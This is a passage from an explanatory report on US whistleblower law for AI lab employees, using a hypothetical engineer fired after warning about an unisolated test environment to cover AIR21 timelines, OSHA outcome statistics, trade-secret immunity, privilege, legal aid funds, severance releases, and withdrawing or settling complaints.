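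### How long it takes

The AIR21 time limits add up to 210 days, not counting the hearing: 60 for the investigation, 30 for objections and 120 for the final order.

The investigation alone often takes longer than the 60 days allotted. According to OSHA, the average open investigation was 151 days old at the end of fiscal 2025, down from 187 a year earlier. OSHA does not give the average time to completion, which is probably longer. The average age fell largely because OSHA formed special teams to work through the oldest cases.

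The Department of Labor gives a "pendency" of 14 months for the judges in fiscal 2025. The figure matches the 725 pending cases divided by the 631 that the judges disposed of that year, so it estimates how long they would need to clear the backlog. It also covers labour disputes other than whistleblower cases. Even so, it suggests that the six months given in the department's undated general guidance is optimistic. The department expects the pendency to reach 20 months in fiscal 2026 and 22 months in fiscal 2027, as the judges face a large increase in injury claims from civilian contractors at overseas military bases.

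The Administrative Review Board took an average of 8.84 months per case in fiscal 2025, more than twice the 120 days allowed for the final order. It received 94 new appeals that year, up from 58 in 2023, and closed 73.

If the hypothetical engineer's case spent five months with OSHA, 14 with a judge and nine with the board, it would last 28 months and leave $700,000 in unpaid salary. If each stage took as long as the department forecasts or targets for fiscal 2027, the total would be about 40 months and $1 million. A new job would reduce the unpaid salary, and a settlement could end the case at any point, but the engineer has to decide whether to file without knowing if either will happen.

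Staffing makes a quick improvement unlikely. OSHA had the equivalent of 145 full-time whistleblower staff in 2023. Its budget request lists 141 in one table and 114 in another for 2025, and 114 for 2026. On the lower figure, each had about 29 new cases in 2025, compared with 22 two years before. The agency completed 3,245 investigations in fiscal 2025 but planned only 2,574 for fiscal 2026, although it described the number of new cases as steady. If about 3,350 arrive again, the backlog will grow by nearly 800, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's aim of cutting it by 2.5%. The agency's target for the average age of an open case in fiscal 2026 is 260 days.

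The same request proposes to leave OSHA with section 11(c), the workplace safety law, and to move the other 24 whistleblower statutes to a new Office of Civil Rights inside the Labor Department. A new AI statute would presumably go there too. The department argues that the new office could hire investigators who know particular subjects, which would be an advantage in AI cases. It also plans for OSHA to give up 38 of its 114 positions, a third, along with about 30% of the complaints. In *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, says the practical effect is unknown and asks which office would take a complaint that falls under both section 11(c) and another statute.

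### Routes under other statutes

| Law | Days to file | Required link between warning and punishment | Move to federal court | Return to work before a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (AIR21) | 90 | Contributing factor | None | OSHA can order it |
| S. 1792 (not in force) | 90 | Contributing factor, through AIR21 | After 180 days | OSHA could order it, through AIR21 |
| Workplace safety (section 11(c)) | 30 | But-for cause | None | Only a court can order it |
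| Trucking | 180 | Contributing factor | After 210 days | OSHA can order it |
| Nuclear power | 180 | Contributing factor | After 365 days | OSHA cannot order it |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 180 | Contributing factor | After 180 days | OSHA can order it |

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act is the weakest of these for an employee. It protects people who complain about hazards to workers, and it accounts for most of OSHA's cases. The employee cannot take the case to a judge. If OSHA finds merit, the Labor Department's lawyers decide whether to sue in federal court. If OSHA dismisses the complaint, the employee has 15 days to ask OSHA to review the decision. OSHA reports that the average review request had been pending for 85 days in fiscal 2025, down from 332.

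Truck drivers get more help from the government. When OSHA finds merit in a trucking complaint, its lawyers present the case at the hearing. The Department of Labor warns drivers that these lawyers represent OSHA, not the driver, and many drivers also hire their own lawyer. Trucking law also allows punitive damages, up to $250,000, unlike AIR21, the nuclear statute and Sarbanes-Oxley.

Nuclear workers can ask for expedited findings after 30 days, half the usual wait, but must wait a year before taking their case to court. OSHA also cannot order their employer to reinstate them while the case continues. A nuclear engineer could therefore go unpaid for much longer than an airline mechanic with the same evidence.

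Sarbanes-Oxley is the closest existing model for S. 1792 because it uses AIR21's burdens of proof and lets employees move their complaints to federal court after 180 days, on the same conditions as the bill. The court then considers the complaint from the beginning. Since a full case takes more than two years, almost any employee whose complaint is still pending after 180 days would qualify to go to court. The 180 days are therefore better understood as a waiting period than as a deadline for the department.

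Filing early therefore matters even to an employee who always intended to go to court. If the engineer filed on 19 April, a week after the dismissal, the case could move to court from mid-October. If the engineer waited until 11 July, the last permitted day, it could not move until early January. One reason to move is that, according to PEER, administrative law judges generally award modest damages, lower than those juries award. But a lawsuit costs more, and moving can affect which other claims the employee may bring later.

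Under Dodd-Frank, the 2010 financial reform law, an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a securities violation can sue in federal court without first going to the Labor Department. The employee ordinarily has six years to sue and can recover double back pay. But the Supreme Court decided in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the employee must first have reported the violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The invented engineer told only a supervisor, and so would have no claim under Dodd-Frank even if the warning had concerned fraud.

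### How complaints end

OSHA publishes the outcomes of its cases, broken down by statute. As of May 2026, the latest figures on its *Data and Statistics* page were for fiscal 2023. In that year the agency made 3,649 determinations. It upheld 23 complaints, dismissed 2,154 and recorded 868 settlements. Employees withdrew 562 complaints and took 42 to federal court.

The figures below combine fiscal years 2018 to 2023 because some statutes have too few cases for a single year to be meaningful. OSHA counts one determination per employee, so a complaint by three colleagues counts as three determinations.

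| Law | Determinations | Upheld | Settled | Withdrawn | Dismissed | Moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (AIR21) | 484 | 13 (2.7%) | 81 (16.7%) | 60 (12.4%) | 330 (68.2%) | Not available |
| Nuclear power | 159 | 2 (1.3%) | 43 (27.0%) | 17 (10.7%) | 91 (57.2%) | 6 (3.8%) |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 9 (1.1%) | 156 (19.4%) | 83 (10.3%) | 466 (58.0%) | 89 (11.1%) |
| Trucking | 1,946 | 27 (1.4%) | 436 (22.4%) | 201 (10.3%) | 1,226 (63.0%) | 56 (2.9%) |
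| Section 11(c) | 12,957 | 105 (0.8%) | 3,443 (26.6%) | 2,443 (18.9%) | 6,966 (53.8%) | Not available |
| All statutes OSHA enforces | 19,003 | 203 (1.1%) | 4,570 (24.0%) | 3,097 (16.3%) | 10,808 (56.9%) | 325 (1.7%) |

An employee is more than twenty times as likely to settle as to receive a finding of merit. The strongest complaints probably end in settlement, because a company that expects to lose has good reason to settle before OSHA issues a finding. The 1% of complaints that receive a merit finding are therefore not the only sound ones. OSHA counts every settlement as a positive outcome for the employee, whether it pays two weeks' wages or two years', and doesn't publish the amounts.

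The dismissal totals likewise combine complaints that were filed too late, lacked sufficient evidence, or came from employees the statute didn't cover. They also leave out what happened next, and an employee whose complaint OSHA dismissed may have won before a judge a year later.

The withdrawals are the hardest outcome to interpret, because OSHA's totals don't give reasons and so can't show how many employees withdrew freely. About one complaint in six was withdrawn, and nearly one in five under section 11(c). Some of these employees will have found another job or chosen a better forum. Others may have run out of money or given in to pressure from their employer. The rate under section 11(c) might be higher because those workers cannot go to court themselves, but it could as easily come from the kinds of workers and disputes involved.

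The Sarbanes-Oxley row is probably the best guide to what S. 1792 would produce for AI workers. About one in nine of those employees moved their cases from OSHA to federal court, by far the highest share in the table. The true figure may be higher, because OSHA's count seems to leave out people who move to court after a judge has taken over the case. The comparison is still loose, because a securities fraud complaint usually rests on financial records and a large body of settled law, and a complaint about a dangerous model would have neither for some years.

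Sarbanes-Oxley complaints also had low success rates in the statute's early years. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, examined all the Labor Department's determinations from the first three years, more than 700 decisions. Employees won 3.6% of the time at OSHA and 6.5% of the time before administrative law judges. Moberly attributed much of this to officials who read the statute's protections too narrowly and sometimes misapplied them. From 2018 to 2023, OSHA upheld nine (1.9%) of the 475 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints that it either upheld or dismissed. Moberly may have counted cases somewhat differently, but there is no sign of improvement.

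A later audit by the Labor Department's inspector general reviewed the quality of section 11(c), Sarbanes-Oxley and trucking investigations from the year to October 2009. Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program* reports that about 80% of the investigations lacked at least one of eight essential elements, that OSHA found merit in 2% of cases, and that 77% ended in dismissal or withdrawal. In fiscal 2018 to 2023, OSHA found merit in 0.9% of cases under the same three statutes, and 72% ended in dismissal or withdrawal.

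## Getting and using a lawyer

The hypothetical engineer could take a complaint through every stage of the Labor Department process without a lawyer, but the company would have one from the start. How well the engineer can match the company's legal help depends on who may represent an employee, how much the employee may tell a lawyer about confidential work, and whether a suitable lawyer will take the case.

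### Who can act for an employee

Another person can file the complaint for the employee. The Taxpayer First Act, which protects people who report tax violations, uses procedures based on AIR21. OSHA's *Filing of retaliation complaint* says employees covered by the Act can have a complaint "filed by any person on their behalf", by phone or in writing. The nuclear and environmental rules on FindLaw have almost the same wording. The wording does not mention consent, but nobody can act on an employee's behalf against the employee's wishes, and OSHA will want to interview the employee anyway.

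The Administrative Review Board read this rule generously in *Barhaghi v. OB/GYN Affiliates & Prosum*. Barhaghi's father and office manager had phoned in the details before the deadline, but an administrative law judge dismissed the complaint as late. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the board reversed, holding that a parent may file even if the employee was able to, and that the date of the call counts as the filing date. S. 1792 would use the AIR21 procedure too, so a partner who phoned OSHA on 11 July could probably save the engineer's claim.

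To represent an employee at a hearing, a lawyer in good standing with a state bar only has to file a notice of appearance. Anyone else needs the judge's approval. Under 29 CFR 18.22 (eCFR, *Representatives*), a non-lawyer must apply in writing and certify that the employee wants the help. The judge can ask for evidence of the person's knowledge, character and communication skills, and can refuse the application after hearing from the employee.

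An engineer's former colleague who understands test environments might explain the danger better than most lawyers, but would probably be worse at questioning the company's witnesses. Their conversations would not normally have the legal protection given to conversations with a lawyer. The colleague also couldn't represent the engineer if the case moved to federal court, where people must represent themselves or use a lawyer.

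A lawyer who wants to withdraw from a case being heard by a Labor Department judge must ask permission, and the judge can refuse if withdrawing would unduly delay the case or harm the client. This gives some protection to an engineer who runs short of money just before the hearing.

Under 29 CFR 18.17, the judges do not appoint or recommend lawyers or give legal help. The Department of Labor's *How to find legal representation* suggests bar associations, referral services, legal aid offices and law school clinics, but warns that most clinics may know little about the department's cases. Legal aid offices serve people in financial need, and an engineer who recently earned $300,000 may have too much saved to qualify.

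When government lawyers argue trucking and section 11(c) cases, their client is the government, so the employee can't decide which arguments they make, and conversations with them may not be confidential. AIR21 cases don't usually have a government prosecutor, so an engineer using S. 1792 would have to present the case alone or find a representative.

### Telling a lawyer about trade secrets

Lab employees often sign confidentiality agreements, and describing how a company tests its models may reveal trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An employee might reasonably fear that explaining the problem to a lawyer would break the law.

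The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 removes part of that risk. Congress put the immunity in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), among the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions. A person who discloses a trade secret to a lawyer is not liable under any federal or state trade-secret law, criminal or civil, if the disclosure meets two conditions:

- The person makes it in confidence.
- The person makes it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

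The immunity also covers confidential disclosures to government officials, and it applies to contractors and consultants as well as employees.

The invented engineer may not meet the second condition, having found a danger without necessarily knowing of any law against it. If the company's published framework promises isolated tests, the open connection may violate SB 53, and the engineer can take that suspicion to a lawyer. If the framework doesn't mention isolation, the engineer may have no violation in mind. A court might still accept that the engineer was investigating one, because people often see a lawyer to find out whether something is illegal. But the wording doesn't cover an engineer who is sure that the connection is legal and wants advice only because it is dangerous.

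In New York, section 740 would protect the engineer's warning to the supervisor, but the federal immunity may not cover explaining that warning to a lawyer.

The engineer's position improves after the dismissal, because the dismissal may be illegal. The engineer can then say that the conversation with the lawyer is about suspected retaliation. The company's best reply is that Congress wrote a separate rule for retaliation lawsuits. That rule lets employees give trade secrets to their lawyers and use them in sealed court filings, which the public can't see. But it covers only people who sue over retaliation "for reporting a suspected violation of law", and a warning about a danger that breaks no law doesn't fit that description. The engineer's reading seems better, since the separate rule adds a permission and doesn't obviously take one away, but the text is inconclusive.

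The rule for retaliation cases also refers to a "lawsuit" and a "court proceeding", and an OSHA complaint is neither. An employee with a case before the Labor Department would do better to rely on the general immunity, which also covers documents filed under seal in "a lawsuit or other proceeding". The department tells parties to ask the judge in advance if they want to keep evidence from the public, and warns that judges have limited power to restrict access.

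Courts have said little about the immunity. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a case in which a dismissed manager sued her former employer for discrimination. The employer counterclaimed, partly because she had passed trade secrets to her lawyer on a company laptop. In 2018 a federal court in Pennsylvania found that the immunity covered the disclosure. But she had made the disclosure under a court order, so the decision is of little help to an employee who contacts a lawyer on their own initiative. Wallerstein and Stabile, in *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation*, report that the immunity has also defeated claims under state trade-secret law.

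The immunity doesn't mention breach of contract, so a lab that couldn't sue under trade-secret law might still claim that the engineer had broken a confidentiality agreement. A court would probably hesitate to enforce an agreement that stopped someone from getting legal advice, but the engineer would need a lawyer to make that argument.

Employers must describe the immunity in any confidentiality agreement with an employee, or refer there to a policy on reporting suspected violations. A company that does neither can still sue that employee over a trade secret, but can't recover its legal fees or exemplary damages, which are extra damages meant to punish. The engineer should therefore show the lawyer the employment contract early.

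### Privilege and copied documents

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential conversations between a client and a lawyer from disclosure to the other side when their purpose is legal advice. It generally covers a first consultation even if the lawyer turns the case down. The company's lawyers and the investigators it pays work for the company, so an employee has no such privilege when talking to them.

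Attorney-client privilege protects the engineer's conversations with the lawyer, not the underlying facts. The company can ask what the engineer saw on the network, but not what the engineer told the lawyer about it. Giving the lawyer an existing test log doesn't make the log privileged.

The engineer can also lose the privilege by emailing the lawyer from a work computer. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California appeal court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not privileged because she had sent them from a work computer that her employer had reserved the right to monitor. *LASST*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's guide to one of the legal funds for AI workers, advises against contacting the fund from a work account, device or network.

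A lawyer who doesn't understand the technology can bring in an expert, and the privilege can extend to the expert's work. This is safer than asking a friend at another lab. The initiative also runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders question independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. That might help the engineer judge whether the danger is real, but a conversation without a lawyer may not be privileged.

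Copying documents is riskier than describing them. The trade-secret immunity covers disclosure, but Congress expressly excluded unauthorised access. An engineer who uses a colleague's password to fetch the network logs has no immunity for doing so, even if the engineer sends them straight to a lawyer.

An employee who had permission to read documents can still face legal trouble for taking them home. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed files and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the trade-secret claim because he had not yet shown that he met the conditions for whistleblower immunity, and it ordered him to hand over the files.

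In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a discrimination case, a federal appeals court listed what matters when an employee gives company documents to a lawyer. The judges considered how the employee got them, who received them and why, how relevant and sensitive they were, what the company's privacy policy said, and whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy. Niswander lost this part of her case largely because the documents had little to do with her claim.

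By these standards, the engineer could probably defend keeping a copy of the written warning. The engineer could not defend copying the model's weights or the full set of attack tests, because neither is needed to prove retaliation. For most other evidence, the engineer can write down each document's date, title and location while still able to remember them. The lawyer can then tell the company to preserve those documents, and can demand them later through discovery.

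Where the complaint is heard affects the risk. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Department of Labor Whistleblowers* explains that a company can't counterclaim against an employee in a Labor Department case. The firm, which represents whistleblowers, lists this among the advantages of staying there. A company could still sue separately over copied files, but it might prefer not to sue a former safety employee publicly. If the engineer moves the complaint to federal court, the company can counterclaim, as the manager's employer did in Pennsylvania.

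### Export-controlled and classified material

Some of what lab employees know is subject to government restrictions as well as company ones. The trade-secret immunity doesn't affect export controls or the laws on classified information.

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose. An engineer can therefore usually discuss such technology with an American lawyer in San Francisco, but the lawyer might break the rules by forwarding a file containing it to a colleague abroad. The engineer should tell the lawyer that material may be export-controlled before sending it.

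Classified information is harder to share with a lawyer, who ordinarily needs a security clearance and the government's permission to receive it. An engineer on a defence project can't assume that attorney-client privilege makes sharing it lawful. The problem might also affect people who have never held a clearance, because under the Atomic Energy Act, data on the design of nuclear weapons can be restricted regardless of who produces it. Someone testing a model's nuclear knowledge could therefore get restricted text in its output.

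The engineer can still get advice in either situation by first sharing only facts that aren't sensitive. A lawyer can work out deadlines and decide whom to ask for permission from just the existence and date of a warning, the date of the dismissal and the reason the company gave. The legal fund likewise asks for a very general description in the first message, with no confidential or classified material.

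### Consulting a lawyer under S. 1792

S. 1792's list of people who may receive a protected disclosure leaves out the employee's own lawyer, whom British law includes.

The omission would matter little to the hypothetical engineer, who had already warned a supervisor. If the company then fired the engineer for hiring a lawyer, the engineer could argue that the warning contributed to the firing, and under AIR21 a small contribution is enough.

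An employee who went to a lawyer first would be less protected. Suppose an engineer asks a lawyer how to report the open connection, and the company finds out and fires the engineer before the report is made. The engineer has provided information only to the lawyer, so the bill's main protections don't clearly apply. The bill also protects people who initiate an investigation. The engineer could argue that getting legal advice was the first step, but a court could easily decide that no investigation had begun.

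A disclosure that a lawyer sends to an agency for a client should qualify, because the client is still providing the information, but it would be safer for Congress to say so. The trade-secret immunity covers disclosures made to officials "directly or indirectly", while S. 1792 has no similar phrase. A short amendment protecting confidential communications with a lawyer would fix this, and would matter most to employees who take advice before acting.

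### Reporting anonymously through a lawyer

A lawyer can also keep an employee's name out of a disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes anonymous tips from anyone, but a person who wants to stay anonymous and qualify for a reward must have a lawyer. The lawyer submits the tip, verifies the client's identity and keeps the signed form. The SEC learns the name before it pays the reward.

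The SEC enforces securities law, so the hypothetical engineer could use this programme only if the open connection made something the company had told investors untrue. This can apply even to a frontier lab that isn't listed on a stock exchange, because the ban on securities fraud also covers private share sales.

California considered a similar programme for privacy violations in AB 2021, which Assembly Member Pilar Schiavo introduced on 17 February 2026 with the support of the state privacy agency, CalPrivacy. National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement* (2026) explains that whistleblowers could have received 15 to 33% of the resulting fines or settlement, but only if they had a lawyer. They could have reported anonymously through that lawyer, and the agency could have charged the company an extra penalty to cover the lawyer's fee. Mondaq's *CalPrivacy Supports Bill Providing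 First-Of-Its-Kind Incentives And Protections For Privacy Whistleblowers* traces the idea partly to California's working group on frontier AI.

The bill seems to have died in committee. LegiScan's *CA AB2021* (2026) shows no action after the Assembly referred it to two committees on 2 March. By August, CalPrivacy no longer listed the bill among those it sponsored in *Legislative Update & Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2026). Legislators had until 31 August to pass bills.

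One argument for requiring a lawyer is that the lawyer can reject weak tips, organise the evidence and answer the agency's questions without revealing the client's name. But the requirement shuts out people who can't find a lawyer, including those whose tip is sound but would bring in too small a fine to interest one. AB 2021's extra penalty would have reduced that problem only for successful tips.

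Anonymity may prevent retaliation, but it makes retaliation harder to prove, because the employee must show that the company knew or suspected who made the disclosure. If only three people had access to the test environment, the company could probably guess who it was, but the engineer would still have to prove that it did. The retaliation complaint can't be anonymous, since OSHA has to tell the employer what the employee alleges.

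### Free and subsidised help for AI workers

The engineer needs a lawyer who knows whistleblower procedure and trade-secret law and can follow an argument about network isolation. Few lawyers can do all three. Some of the large firms that might have such a lawyer will already have worked for the company, and professional conflict-of-interest rules could prevent them from acting against it.

An engineer on a work visa may need a second lawyer for immigration advice. Ganz and Koch point out in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026) that many AI workers are not US citizens and could lose their right to stay in the country if they are dismissed. People on the common H-1B visa usually have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave. They would have a month longer than that to file an AIR21 complaint.

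AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees* puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000. It lists three organisations that give AI whistleblowers free legal advice and grants. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) specialises in AI safety. Psst.org covers technology companies generally and can match workers with similar concerns so they can come forward together. The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers in several industries since 2017. All three offer confidential consultations before any disclosure, and the first consultation can be anonymous.

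| Organisation | Where | Pays outside lawyers | Pays other costs of proceedings | Pays living expenses during the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | US legal issues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Psst.org | Worldwide | To a limited extent | Yes | Yes |
| The Signals Network | Worldwide | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not long term |

LASST doesn't ask whistleblowers to prove financial need, so the engineer's former salary would not rule out funding. It can pay for technical experts and for defending against retaliation, but prefers to pay after the client has incurred the expense. Each organisation can reject any case, and none promises to cover a claim that lasts two years or more.

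The LASST fund may no longer be open. The AI Whistleblower Initiative last updated its comparison in November 2025, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry from April 2026, marks the fund as inactive. The directory could be wrong, and the engineer can check by writing to LASST, but with a 90-day deadline it would be sensible to contact another organisation at the same time.

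The initiative doesn't name the funds' donors, describing them only as passionate about the risks from AI. An engineer has good reason to ask who they are, particularly whether any of them has invested in a competing lab. Under the professional rules in most states, a lawyer whose fee comes from someone else must have the client's consent and must not let the payer influence the work. The client decides whether to settle, which matters because LASST also supports lawsuits meant to have a wider effect, so it might prefer a public judgment when the engineer would prefer a quick payment.

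In the EU, Article 20 of the Whistleblower Directive requires national governments to provide some of this help. They must give people who report breaches free, independent and easily accessible advice on procedures and on protection against retaliation. Public authorities must also help whistleblowers deal with other bodies that can protect them. In France, for example, a worker can ask the Defender of Rights, an independent state authority, for an opinion on whether they qualify as a whistleblower. That opinion could influence a dispute with an employer.

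Article 20 requires governments to provide legal aid only in criminal cases and cross-border civil cases, under the EU's existing rules on who qualifies. In an ordinary dismissal case, legal aid depends on national law. An employee in Paris can therefore expect free advice about a retaliation claim, but might still have to pay someone to argue it. Governments may also offer financial and psychological support, but they don't have to.

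### Time to consult a lawyer before signing a release

A dismissed employee may need a lawyer sooner than court deadlines suggest, because companies often offer severance pay on the day of dismissal in return for a release of claims. Such an offer can put heavy pressure on the employee, as OpenAI's exit papers did in 2024 with their short deadlines.

The federal Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 applies when an employer asks a worker aged 40 or over to release age discrimination claims. The employer must advise the worker in writing to consult a lawyer and allow at least 21 days to consider the offer, or 45 days if it is part of a group exit programme. Workers can sign sooner, but they always have seven days after signing to change their minds.

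The Act concerns age discrimination and helps whistleblowers only indirectly. Companies usually put every claim into a single release, so an older engineer gets 21 days to ask about the retaliation complaint too. If the company allows only a week, an employee who signs keeps the age claim but may still have given up the retaliation complaint.

California's rule applies to employees of any age. An employer offering a separation agreement must tell the employee about the right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days to do so. The employee can sign earlier, but the employer may not encourage this by threatening to withdraw the offer or by offering better terms for signing early.

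Suppose the company offers the invented engineer three months' pay, $75,000, on 12 April. A 45-year-old engineer would have until 3 May to decide and, if they signed that day, could cancel until 10 May. A 30-year-old in California would have about a week. That may be enough time to have a lawyer read the agreement, but probably not to find one who can also judge whether the retaliation complaint is worth more than $75,000. A 30-year-old in a state with no such rule would have only as long as the company allowed.

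## Withdrawing or settling a complaint

Once an employee has filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, the department can refuse to let the employee withdraw it and can reject a settlement that both sides have signed. An employee who signs a release on the day of dismissal, before complaining to anyone, deals only with the company.

### Why employees withdraw, and why an agency might refuse

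Some employees withdraw because the company has agreed to pay them, and others because they are worn out. After eight months the hypothetical engineer would have lost $200,000 in salary, and a new employer might prefer someone who isn't in the middle of a dispute. An employee may also give in to pressure, for example if a former manager hints that a good reference depends on dropping the case. Others have found a better place to complain, which for an engineer in New York might be the state courts.

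An employee who wants to move a case to federal court shouldn't withdraw it first. OSHA tells staff in its investigations manual to keep the case open until they receive a stamped copy of the court complaint, which the employee must send within seven days of filing it. If the employee withdraws instead, the investigator must explain that the employee gives up all rights to object or seek review, and that OSHA will not reopen the case. The employee may or may not still be able to bring the claim elsewhere.

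OSHA usually grants a request to withdraw. Its manual gives four examples of when staff might refuse:

- the employee is acting under duress
- other employees are in a similar position
- dropping the case would harm other people at the workplace
- the employer has a discriminatory policy or practice.

Suppose the company in the invented case had dismissed three engineers over the same warning, then paid the one with the best records to withdraw. The other two would find it harder to prove that the company punishes such warnings, and colleagues still working there would learn that complaints achieve nothing. OSHA could reasonably want to finish that investigation even though the engineer who settled was content.

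### Withdrawing under Sarbanes-Oxley and AIR21

Before OSHA dockets a complaint, the employee can simply decide not to pursue it, and OSHA closes the file. After that, the employee needs approval. The Sarbanes-Oxley rule, 29 CFR 1980.111, which FindLaw reproduces, works as follows:

| Stage | What the employee can withdraw | Who must approve | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either side objects to OSHA's findings | The complaint, orally or in writing | OSHA | OSHA closes the case |
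| Before an administrative law judge | The employee's own objections, in writing | The judge | OSHA's findings become the final order, unless the other side has also objected |
| Before the Administrative Review Board | The employee's own petition for review, in writing | The board | The judge's decision becomes the final order, unless the other side has also petitioned |

Once either side has objected to OSHA's findings, the employee can no longer withdraw the complaint, but can withdraw their own objection. If OSHA dismissed the engineer's complaint and the engineer withdraws the objection, the dismissal becomes the department's final order. If OSHA found for the engineer and only the company objected, the engineer has no objection to withdraw and the case continues. The engineer's obvious option is then to settle, which the company would probably welcome.

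The aviation rule (29 CFR 1979.111, also on FindLaw) differs slightly from the Sarbanes-Oxley rule. An airline worker must withdraw in writing. Both rules let workers withdraw a complaint before anyone objects, but the aviation rule doesn't expressly forbid withdrawal afterwards. A worker could therefore ask a judge for permission at that stage, though the judge could fairly reply that the rule doesn't provide for it. The rule also doesn't specify what becomes final when someone withdraws an objection.

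Neither rule includes a test for approving a withdrawal, so the examples in OSHA's manual are the main guide. The manual is an internal instruction that gives employees no enforceable rights, so an engineer couldn't win an appeal merely by showing that an investigator had ignored it.

### Other agencies' rules

The government's control over the case is more explicit under section 11(c), the workplace safety law. OSHA explains in *Withdrawal of complaint* (29 CFR 1977.17) that an employee's request to withdraw does not necessarily end the investigation, because enforcement also serves the public. The employee alone cannot remove the Secretary of Labor's authority, but OSHA gives a "voluntary and uncoerced" request careful consideration and substantial weight.

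The Labor Department itself brings section 11(c) cases to court, so it can continue without the employee's agreement, although it may struggle to prove a case without the employee's evidence. AIR21 cases normally have no government lawyer, so if a judge refused to let an engineer withdraw, there might be nobody to argue the case. The power to refuse a withdrawal is therefore most useful in AIR21 cases during OSHA's own investigation.

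The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles discrimination complaints, has a similar rule. Under 29 CFR 1601.10, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Withdrawal of a charge by a person claiming to be aggrieved*, only the person who claims to have suffered discrimination can withdraw the charge, and only with the commission's consent. Local directors can consent if the withdrawal "will not defeat the purposes" of the discrimination statutes. This test requires the director to consider other workers as well as the one making the request.

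A worker needs consent to withdraw a charge from the National Labor Relations Board, which hears complaints that employers or unions have interfered with workers' rights to organise. Under 29 CFR 102.9, that consent must come from the regional director before the hearing, the administrative law judge during it and the board itself once the case has moved there. Once the charge is withdrawn, the same official must dismiss any formal complaint based on it (National Labor Relations Board, 2013), so the withdrawal also ends the government's case.

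### How officials check for pressure

OSHA can refuse a withdrawal made under duress, but its staff have few instructions for detecting duress. The investigator should get a signed request if possible, and must record an oral request or confirm it in writing. The employee has to give a reason and say whether there is a settlement. A supervisor then reviews the request. The section on withdrawals in OSHA's manual includes no instruction to ask whether anyone has threatened the employee.

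Investigators must look more closely when there is a settlement. The employee must understand the terms and have had a chance to consult a lawyer or other representative. If the agreement also bars the employee from working for the company again, or for other companies, the investigator must ask whether this restricts the employee's ability to work in their field and whether the money makes up for it. If the employee has no lawyer, the investigator must also ask whether they understand the restriction and accept it voluntarily. OSHA tells investigators to watch for threats and for promises of money that don't appear in the agreement. It would be useful to ask the same questions about any withdrawal.

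The EEOC relies partly on a signed statement to guard against coerced withdrawals. On a withdrawal form from the EEOC (1994), the person states that nobody has coerced them and gives a reason for withdrawing. The form also says that retaliation for filing a charge is unlawful and that the commission is still prepared to proceed. That could help someone who didn't know the employer's threats were illegal, but a person frightened enough to drop a case may also sign the statement out of fear. The labour board's rule requires consent but includes no test for coercion.

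Lack of money wouldn't normally count as duress under any of these rules. An engineer who withdraws a complaint because their savings have run out can truthfully say that nobody forced them to. A year of delay by the company can lead to such a withdrawal without any threats, and the official reviewing it would see nothing improper.

### Getting a settlement approved

Under Sarbanes-Oxley and AIR21, a settlement reached before anyone objects to OSHA's findings needs OSHA's approval. A later settlement needs approval from the judge or the Administrative Review Board, whichever has the case. OSHA's approval makes the Department of Labor a consenting party to the settlement, along with the employee and the company.

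OSHA checks that the agreement is knowing and voluntary, gives the employee appropriate relief and is consistent with public policy. The relief doesn't have to be complete, and an employee may accept less to finish sooner. Waiting for approval makes the agreement more enforceable, because an approved settlement counts as a final order of the Secretary of Labor. If the company stopped paying after the first instalment, the engineer could ask a federal court to enforce the order.

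Reviewers seem reluctant to reject a settlement because the amount is low, so an engineer who accepts too little shouldn't expect OSHA to step in. In *Rivera v. Bristol-Myers Barceloneta*, a 1993 clean air case, a Labor Department official had concluded that the employee should receive $300,000, but the employee settled for $8,000. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, the judge recommended approval because he saw no basis for calling the amount unfair and because the employee had a lawyer.

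OSHA looks much harder at terms that restrict what the employee can tell the government. It will not approve an agreement that requires the employee:

- to stay away from government investigations or proceedings, or withhold information from them
- to warn the company before contacting an agency
- to state that they have never reported anything to the government, or know of no violation
- to give up a government whistleblower reward, or hand part of one to the company.

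A general promise of confidentiality can have the same effect, even if it makes an exception for whatever the law allows, because the employee may not know what the law allows. OSHA asks the parties to remove such terms or add a prominent statement that the employee may still talk to agencies and testify without telling the company. The statement doesn't mention journalists. The parties can agree to keep the settlement itself confidential, but it becomes a government record that OSHA may have to release under the Freedom of Information Act.

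Whether OSHA accepts other terms depends on the circumstances. If the company offered the engineer $150,000 and demanded $1 million for any breach of confidentiality, OSHA could refuse because the penalty exceeds the payment. OSHA also disfavors a promise not to work for any company that does business with the employer. Such a promise could exclude the engineer from most of the jobs they are qualified for, because frontier AI companies buy computing power from their competitors and sell models to each other's customers.

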